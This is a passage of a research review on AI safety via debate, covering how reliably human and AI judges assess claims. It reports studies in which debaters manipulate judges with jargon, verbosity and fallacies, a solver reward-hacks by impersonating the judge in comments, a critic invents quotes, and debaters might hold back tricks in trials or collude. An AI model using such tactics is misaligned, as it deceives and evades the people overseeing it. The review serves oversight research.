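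Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Judges with sceptical views gained about as much from debate as the others did, going from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent. They also improved after consultancy, from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent, so debate had no clear advantage for them.

A single adviser could do a lot of harm. In 140 consultancies, the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49 per cent of those judges kept the right answer. Consultancy also left judges with a poor sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent, and 0.231 after debate,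 only slightly better than 0.25.

The final accuracy of 70 per cent is not directly comparable with the 58 per cent in the study of unfamiliar science. The COVID-19 judges started 22 points higher, could question the debaters, and heard arguments that cited reference sources given to the AI systems. Each person also judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would. Debate raised accuracy more on unfamiliar science (by 16 points, against seven for COVID-19), but the judges in that study had more errors to correct.

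Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. No comparable figure therefore exists for people on that subject.

Both studies found some benefit for human judges even when there was no hidden text, unlike an older study of AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before weaker models, including GPT-3.5, on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate improved on the judge's unaided answers. On mathematics, logic and science questions without such an article, it helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained to answer questions but not to judge debates. Those models are now obsolete, and the study used them as substitutes for human judges.

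### Experts against skilled non-experts

Searching the web does not make up for missing expertise on hard questions. For *GPQA*, the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that would be hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists with, or working towards, a doctorate in the same field got 65 per cent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, although they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 per cent.

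The 31-point gap is the clearest measure of how much specialist training can matter, but it does not measure performance on leaf claims. The questions are deliberately hard, and most need several steps of reasoning. Nobody broke them down for the non-experts or told them where an opposing argument failed. A non-expert who could not answer a chemistry question might have been able to judge one disputed step in the solution.

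Kenton and colleagues used the same questions in two forms. In one, the debaters had an explanation of the answer that they could quote to the judge, so the judge could settle part of a specialist question by reading. Repeating the comparison with lay human judges and explanations from specialists would show how much of the 31-point gap explanations can close.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts also make mistakes outside easy cases, so sending them a claim instead of teaching a lay judge may not settle it. In *GPQA*, the specialists missed 35 per cent of the questions in their own field. After Rein and colleagues discounted errors that the specialists recognised as clear mistakes in retrospect, the figure was still 26 per cent, though some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions. The PhD students who checked research reports also missed many planted errors when working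 without help.

Official answers written by experts can be wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions contributed by specialists. FutureHouse (2025), a research organisation, argued in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. This estimate comes from outside critics, and it depends on judgments about whether the published papers are correct and support the claims they are cited for.

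Mathematics leaves less room for such disputes, but errors still occur. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of difficult problems written by mathematicians. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the correction addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

These rates apply to whole problems, many of which take an expert hours or days, and a single step should be easier to get right. But they still matter for counting specialist claims, because researchers would need a trusted answer for each leaf to know whether lay judges had failed, and one expert's word would not be enough for the hardest leaves. An honest debater could also fail to convince an expert judge who shares the mistake in the official answer.

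## Mistakes a debater can provoke

In most measurements of how well people judge small claims, nobody was trying to make the judges fail. The freelancers who checked biographies read facts that a program had split into short, plain sentences. A debater rewarded for winning would not write that way. It could steer the debate towards claims that judges already get wrong, as described earlier. It could also present a claim in a way that misleads judges who would have judged a plain version correctly.

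A judge can easily check the claim "The expedited service takes two weeks." If Bob instead writes that "priority adjudication concludes within the statutory ten-day processing window" and surrounds this with three paragraphs on passport law, a judge who would have looked up the plain sentence may accept this version without checking it.

A debater doesn't have to intend any of this, because training on verdicts reinforces whatever wording wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns of a similar effect in AI-written research, where optimisation pressure shifts mistakes towards the kinds human reviewers are least likely to catch. Judges may therefore be less accurate in a debate than their accuracy on neutral claims suggests.

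### Rhetoric in detective-story debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far rhetoric can move human judges. The study used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI system accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. The judges had not read the story, and both systems had to keep to its facts. Each side gave three speeches, in which it presented favourable facts, argued its case and replied to its opponent.

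Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated versions, for a total of 68. A manipulated version used one of four devices, on either the true or the false side:

- **Anchoring.** The later speeches keep returning to the facts from that side's opening.
- **Fallacies.** The speeches rely on faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- **Jargon.** The speeches use legal or forensic terms that add nothing.
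- **Verbosity.** The speeches are longer and include one extra supporting reason.

The 369 participants, recruited online, each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. Overall, the devices shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. All four estimates point the same way, but none is statistically significant alone:

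| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 74 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 76 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 75 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 72 |

The average of 8.6 points combines unequal effects for the two speakers. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 67 per cent of the time when the first speaker used a device and 50 per cent when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half of that gap. In the ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 71 per cent of the time. Compared with those debates, the devices gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. Only 72 people judged the four ordinary debates, so the imbalance may be partly due to chance.

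Liu and colleagues also selected which manipulated debates to use. They first showed each one to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Unscreened jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection, and training on human verdicts would select for what works on people.

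Judges were right only about half the time, even in the ordinary debates, and people who are close to guessing are easy to sway. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a device shifts the log-odds of a verdict by a fixed amount. If the same shift applied to a claim that judges normally get wrong 5 per cent of the time, their error rate would rise to about 7 per cent. This is an extrapolation, because the participants judged whole debates and never isolated claims.

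Few judges recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55 per cent of those who had seen a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49 per cent of those who had seen an ordinary one. Only 30 per cent correctly named the manipulated side. These judges were no better than the others at finding the culprit. They voted for the manipulated side less often (48 per cent against 63 per cent), but some may have called it biased because they had just voted against it. Familiarity with the device made no difference, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

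In one story, the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. A judge who read a padded argument against an innocent colonel found it more persuasive because it stressed the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may exist because the stories where it spoke first were easier, rather than because of speaking order.

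### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

Knowing which answer an AI system prefers can also mislead a judge, even without any rhetorical device. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies with two-answer questions on law, medicine and Lojban. In both, the AI system was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always.

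In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, asked GPT-3.5 their own questions, and then answered again. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

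| Study | What participants had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing (first answers) | 55% |
| First | Conversation with the AI | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| Second | The AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | The AI's answer, research questions and online research | 73% |
| Second | Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

Overall, arguments for both answers did not significantly increase the accuracy gained from talking to the AI (*p* = 0.43), and the research questions made no significant difference either (*p* = 0.19). Among the 67 freelancers who took part first, those with research questions did slightly worse than the rest. That difference disappeared in a later group of 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research questions may have been too weak to help, since specialists thought only about 40 per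 cent of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Copying the AI's answer every time would have scored 75 per cent, at least as high as any of these groups. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that people working with a language model beat both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from that experiment and concluded that the participants had probably contributed facts the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

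In the second study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even with the extra bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people who found support for any of the AI's statements may have counted it as support for its conclusion. If so, a debater could protect one false claim by surrounding it with true ones that are easy to verify. But misleading search results could also have raised confidence in wrong answers, and the group that worked without AI was too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

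An AI's answer may influence a judge who hasn't seen it. A judge deciding whether a system is telling the truth about its own safety can guess what it will claim, and so starts with a belief that favours one side. Judges still held such beliefs after many of the debates on unfamiliar science.

### Whether an opponent can expose the manipulation

Researchers call it "judge hacking" when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. Juries help if jurors make different mistakes, but a trick that works on most people will also work on most jurors.

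*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes shared errors of this kind as a weak point acknowledged in both UK AISI's safety case and the AI company Anthropic's research agenda. Its summary offers only a partial remedy.

The standard reply is that the other debater can expose the trick. Alice can restate Bob's claim in plain words, point out that his three paragraphs contain no evidence of when the passport will arrive, and show the judge the office's backlog. This reply applies the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie to rhetoric.

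A reply to a manipulative passage helps only if the judge can still weigh it fairly. Some passages might prevent that, much as an attack can exploit faulty software. The rules could let Alice accuse her opponent of manipulation, stop the judge from reading further, and have the debate decided by a lottery that she wins with probability *p*. But a debater who expects to lose could then make a false accusation and win with probability *p*, or attempt manipulation, get caught, and win with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is 25 per cent, a manipulator who gets caught still wins three times in four. No value of *p* deters both, so somebody has to decide whether the accusation is true, and they could misjudge that too.

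To create a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's later speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the ordinary version, so the opponent never responded to the fallacy or the jargon. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well an opponent can counter these devices. In a fairer test of debate, the opponent would see the device and could object to it, but could also use devices of its own.

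The first study by Recchia and colleagues offers a little support for the reply. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong, participants who had read arguments for both answers were right more often than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it covers only one question per participant.

### Whether errors lean towards acceptance

A judge may do badly because they cannot tell true claims from false ones, or because they say yes too readily. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges in debate with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates these two problems. Let *T* be the share of true claims that judges accept and *F* the share of false claims that they accept. In one common version,

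sensitivity = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*), and lean = ½[*z*(*T*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A sensitivity of zero means judges cannot tell true from false. A positive lean means they accept false claims at a higher rate than they reject true ones.

The published results are enough to work out both numbers for the experts in *FindTheFlaws* and for the lay people in Recchia and colleagues' first study:

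| Judges | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Sensitivity | Lean towards acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law experts | 18% | 4% | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Lojban expert | 13% | 1% | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| Clinicians, majority of three | 10% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Lay people questioning GPT-3.5 | 63% | 18% | 0.6 | 0.62 |

For the lay participants, a "claim" is the AI's preferred answer. Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question on which that answer was wrong; 72 answered that question correctly and 120 did not. Their overall accuracy of 71 per cent implies that they rejected about 18 per cent of the AI's right answers.

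By this measure, lay people were hardly more inclined to accept answers than the Lojban expert was. They accepted far more false answers mainly because they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their inclination to accept was partly reasonable, since they knew the AI was usually right. The 63 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted participants who ended at exactly 50 per cent as wrong.

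The human evidence therefore suggests that people lean towards accepting claims in several settings, including Ought's experiment, but the clinicians are an exception. None of it shows how a skilled debater affects this tendency. Liu and colleagues' participants chose between two suspects, so they could not err towards yes or no.

AI judges often have the same bias. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Judges were more likely to accept a solution, right or wrong, when the model that produced it argued for it. In three of the five model pairings, adding a critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections about the same.

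The lean varied between models, however. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions before it read any arguments. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and it made the judge less careful. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, because it summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

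These rates are a poor guide to human judges. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than AI models in every set-up they tested, and people may also err in a different direction.

### What training against a fallible judge does

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and did not learn from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied debaters that do learn from verdicts. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts determine the reward. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

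A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer eight times. The share of favourable votes, *r*, was the solver's reward. The judge did not change during training. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, but in these runs they used them only to measure progress.

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to pose as the judge or an opponent in comments. Such comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

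In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution and received a reward of 1 − *r*. Unlike the solver trained alone, this solver did not impersonate anyone late in training, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the right answers. It then held steady, whereas the accuracy of the solver trained alone declined after its peak.

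This is the best evidence here that an opponent can protect a weak judge, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The judge then rejected right solutions along with wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning almost every time, but they also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake.

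Telling the critic to be honest did not help. Under one set of instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. By late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack, because only attacks earned a reward.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotes from the solver or falsely said the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, though the solver's replies came to rely on capital letters and accusations.

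According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar set-up. The solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this led the researchers to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. The two studies also used different models and methods, so it is unclear which difference matters.

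People would probably notice a solution that pretends to be the judge. Length may sway them more easily. It had the largest estimated effect on Liu and colleagues' participants, though the estimate was not statistically significant. Debaters trained against human verdicts could also find weaknesses that AI judges do not share.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy for the critic to learn from. An honest debater may therefore find the false step in an argument and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

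## Ways to make the last judgment more reliable

If a judge accepts a false step even after an honest debater points it out, better debaters will not help. The judge could instead work with colleagues, get assistance, answer an easier question, or be allowed to pass the claim on. Most of these measures reduce careless mistakes, but mistakes that judges share are much harder to remove.

### Adding judges

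Suppose three judges each have an 80 per cent chance of being right about a claim, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20 to 10.4 per cent. It cuts nothing if the same fifth of claims misleads everybody. In the middle row of this table, a tenth of the claims mislead every judge and the remaining errors are random:

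| Judges' errors | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Half shared | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Voting makes the judgment less reliable when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a debater's wording leaves each of three independent judges with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time.

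In practice, voting improves accuracy much less than it would if judges made errors independently. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and majorities of about five ratings were right 80.6 per cent. Five independent judges would have reached about 90 per cent. The results would fit a simple pattern in which everyone was wrong about 19 per cent of the sentences and each person was right 93 per cent of the time on the rest. The real pattern is surely less tidy, and some apparent shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

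Voting cannot supply knowledge that none of the voters has. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), voting among lay people raised accuracy only from 38.3 to 44.3 per cent on GPQA's specialist questions and from 9.5 to 12.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. In Carro and colleagues' panels, voting was also least accurate when most members started with a false belief.

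Each extra judge costs as much as the first. A stricter voting rule can reduce false acceptances further, but it also rejects more true claims, as Ought's near-veto did. If three independent judges each wrongly accept 20 per cent of false claims and wrongly reject 20 per cent of true ones, and all three must accept, then 0.8 per cent of false claims pass but only 51 per cent of true ones do.

Practice may improve reliability more cheaply than voting. When Jain and colleagues later used the same pool of workers, single ratings were right 82.7 per cent of the time, a bigger improvement than voting had produced. Part of that improvement could have come from better workers being more likely to return, rather than from practice.

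### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can find sources that a judge would miss, which should reduce errors caused by poor searching. But it can also persuade the judge of its own mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. Workers saw the claim alone or with one of four kinds of help, and the results depended on whether GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict:

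| What workers saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers scored 74 per cent with the explanation, 73 per cent with the passages and 59 per cent with the claim alone. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. The right-hand column is a better guide to debate than these overall figures, because GPT-3.5 was used to give correct answers and was right on 78 per cent of the claims, whereas a dishonest debater supplies a wrong explanation every time.

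Explanations for both sides helped workers avoid the wrong verdict, but did no better than the passages. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, but GPT-3.5, told to defend the claim, wrote that he ranked third, and some workers believed it. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

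Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's output help human judges. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each factual claim in a sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of this output or worked unaided. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

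Workers' accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and selected quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict (*p* = .023). Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86 per cent where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers where it was wrong. Seeing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither raised nor lowered workers' accuracy.

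Both studies support giving the judge sources instead of conclusions. However, this assistant had no reason to hide evidence, while the dishonest consultants in the hidden-story experiments misled judges with genuine quotes. The benefit may also be temporary. Among the more practised workers in the later round, the evidence made no significant difference, and the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

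### Whether an assisted judgment is still a human check

A person who approves whatever an AI system says adds nothing, so the useful measure is how often people are right when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report this rate for 3,957 questions on subjects including factual accuracy, fairness, and unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers and took the most common answer from groups of three.

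Some workers received three candidate answers with reasons from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order. Others worked through sub-questions that Gemini had written and mostly answered in advance. The figures for questions the AI got right follow from the paper's other results:

| Help | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
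| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Sub-questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but groups with help gave the right answer to only about a fifth of the questions the AI got wrong, down from more than a third. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with sub-questions. Candidate answers often failed to help even when the right one was on the list. In a dataset about lying AI systems, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

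The comparison was not randomised, and "the AI was wrong" refers to the model's separate answer rather than the advice each worker saw. Still, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed workers an AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

So an assisted judgment can count as a human check only if people still catch the assistant's errors. The quotes in the DeepMind study met this condition, but the two methods in the table did not. Even with good evidence, some errors remain. In the DeepFact audits, experts kept every mistake they shared with the AI agent. Using a different AI model as the assistant may help less than one would hope, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's (about 0.41).

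Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice, but they did not test this. Asking first would at least record what the person thought independently, though it would require a second judgment for each claim.

### Asking a person only when the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. They ran the AI 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and otherwise used the majority verdict of human judges.

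The AI alone was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Sending the uncertain ones to people raised this to 89.3 per cent, and giving those people the quotes raised it to 91.3 per cent. The researchers chose the uncertainty threshold using the same sentences, which may have inflated the result, although other thresholds also improved accuracy.

People judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so the 91.3 per cent does not measure human accuracy. On those 280, majorities of those who had the quotes were right 84.5 per cent of the time. The published rates imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which no one reviewed under this scheme.

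Newer studies found almost no gain from routing. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and judges. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, human or AI. A perfect router choosing between Sonnet and unaided people would have reached 78.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone, but the routers failed to identify the cases where the person's answer should be preferred.

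Routing only the AI's low-confidence answers to human judges saves their time, but it removes the human check on answers where the AI is confident and wrong. On the deception questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A debater trained to win would also have a strong incentive to sound confident.

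### Narrowing the dispute

Another way to help a judge is to have the AI systems settle as much as they can between themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from human mediation. Two AI models start with different answers. In each turn, both models identify the crux, which is the premise, inference or sub-question on which the dispute depends. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. A judge then reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

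In the passport dispute, such a discussion might reveal that Bob means the time at the office and Alice means the time until delivery. They could then agree on the arrival date or leave the judge with one clear question about the post. This would remove errors caused by ambiguity or by a long argument that the judge cannot follow.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, on each of which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. They measured how often the judge's final answer was correct. Every judge was an AI model, and none was human. These are averages over two weak judges, two pairs of models and three sets of questions:

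| Procedure | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, but a judge would first need to know which model was better. The advantage over debate was 4.3 points with one pair of models and 21.3 with the other. In another test with the first pair, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

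The judge contributed very little. The models eventually agreed on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the agreed answer was wrong, the model that started with the right answer had abandoned it, and the judge almost never objected. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

They also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. A dishonest model could keep defending its answer until an honest but uncertain one gave in. For supervision, it might be safer to have the two sides only find the crux and let a person judge it, with both positions still on record. Nobody has yet tested whether people judge these narrower questions more accurately.

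### Sending specialist claims to experts

An expert can remove errors that come from missing knowledge, such as failing to consider caffeine withdrawal. The main drawback is the time required, which was 25 minutes per sentence for DeepFact's checks. At that rate, experts would need more than 400 hours to check 1,000 claims, or about 83 hours to check only a fifth of them.

Somebody must recognise which claims need an expert, and a lay judge may not notice when a claim requires specialist knowledge. Suppose experts get 90 per cent of specialist claims right, lay judges get 60 per cent right, and the sorting process sends 80 per cent of these claims to experts. Average accuracy would be 84 per cent. But if a debater learned to phrase specialist claims so that they looked ordinary, those claims would go to lay judges, who would get only 60 per cent of them right.

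Letting either debater ask for an expert would make such claims harder to hide. A debater could also use requests to delay the debate or raise its cost, but capping the number of requests per debate would limit this. Experts still share the mistakes of their field, and none of the debate experiments described above tested sending single disputed claims to experts.

### Letting a judge abstain

A judge who may decline to answer can avoid guessing. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 claims right, but is unsure about 30 and would get only 17 of those right. By abstaining on the 30, the judge gets 63 of the remaining 70 right, or 90 per cent. However, the 30 claims remain unsettled, and the judge is still confidently wrong about seven others.

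There is little available evidence on how well people would use this option. Workers in the DeepMind study could answer "can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error.

Letting the judge abstain also gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. If both sides receive half a point for an abstention, a debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning a ruling does better when the judge abstains. Buhl and colleagues note that an obfuscated argument could also force a draw under classic debate rules.

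Other scoring rules create a different version of the problem. In the review procedure of Zhang and colleagues, a claim fails by default if the person reaches no verdict in the time allowed. This protects against false claims, but in a debate, an opponent could defeat a true claim by wasting time. When a judge abstains, it might be better to pass the claim to an expert or demand a better source, so that confusing the first judge earns no points by itself.

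Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to be systematically wrong about. If judges persistently believe that the passport service takes two weeks, an honest Alice could block that claim and force Bob to argue from the office's records. This would help with the false acceptances that are hardest for an honest challenger to prevent. But a dishonest Alice could block a true claim that Bob's argument needs, so the rules would have to limit blocks or require a reason for each, which somebody would then have to judge.

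### Auditing judges with known answers

An organiser can mix claims with known answers into a judge's work without revealing which they are. This identifies careless judges and measures separately how often judges accept false claims and how often they reject true ones, though it does not correct individual verdicts. DeepFact tested its experts this way with hidden sentences and found that their confidence was misplaced.

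A useful audit needs many claims. A judge who accepts 5 per cent of false claims has a 4.8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of rejecting 59 in a row, so rejecting all of 59 randomly drawn false claims is reasonable evidence that a judge's error rate on such claims is below 5 per cent. Similar evidence for a rate below 1 per cent requires rejecting all of 299. At 25 minutes per claim, that is about 125 hours of judging, plus the time to write the claims and confirm the answers.

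The result applies only to claims like those in the audit, which may be easier than the ones a debater would choose. A more demanding audit would reward an AI system for finding claims with known answers that judges get wrong, and then test new judges on those claims. The claims should look like the judges' ordinary work, since judges who recognised a test would probably take more care.

### What the safety case asks of human judges

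A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. For its argument to hold, people's systematic error and the imitating model's systematic error must each stay within a known limit. The first requirement is at risk if people wrongly believe that the passport service takes two weeks, and the second is at risk if the model predicts that people would accept that claim when they would reject it.

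Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to meet the first demand. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, researchers could compare verdicts with the truth, though the results might not carry over to other subjects. In other fields, they could look for signs of known biases, but this would miss unknown ones. The main worry for the second demand is that a model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Tests might show that the model is incapable of this, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable model.

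They also leave open how much systematic error is too much. That depends partly on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. If sabotaging a research project took ten bad actions and the system performed 1,000 actions per project, its error rate would have to be below 1 per cent. But there is no fixed rule for converting a judge's error rate into the system's, because debaters can steer towards the claims that judges get wrong.

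In the proposed setting, a finished research paper must survive several debates before anyone uses it. This repetition protects against random errors, but not against a false claim that fools the judge every time.

Convincing evidence would have to come from trials in which debaters are trained against the same judges being tested. Researchers would take leaf claims from those debates, establish the answers independently, and report separately how often judges accept false claims and reject true ones. Having several people and the model that imitates them judge each claim would help to distinguish one person's random slips from errors people share and from the model's failures to imitate them. Because the sketch concerns AI research, at least some of the claims should come from that field.

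Even then, an AI debater that held back its most effective tricks would make the judges look more reliable in the trial than they are. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking when it happens during training, and they do not yet have a robust way to rule it out.
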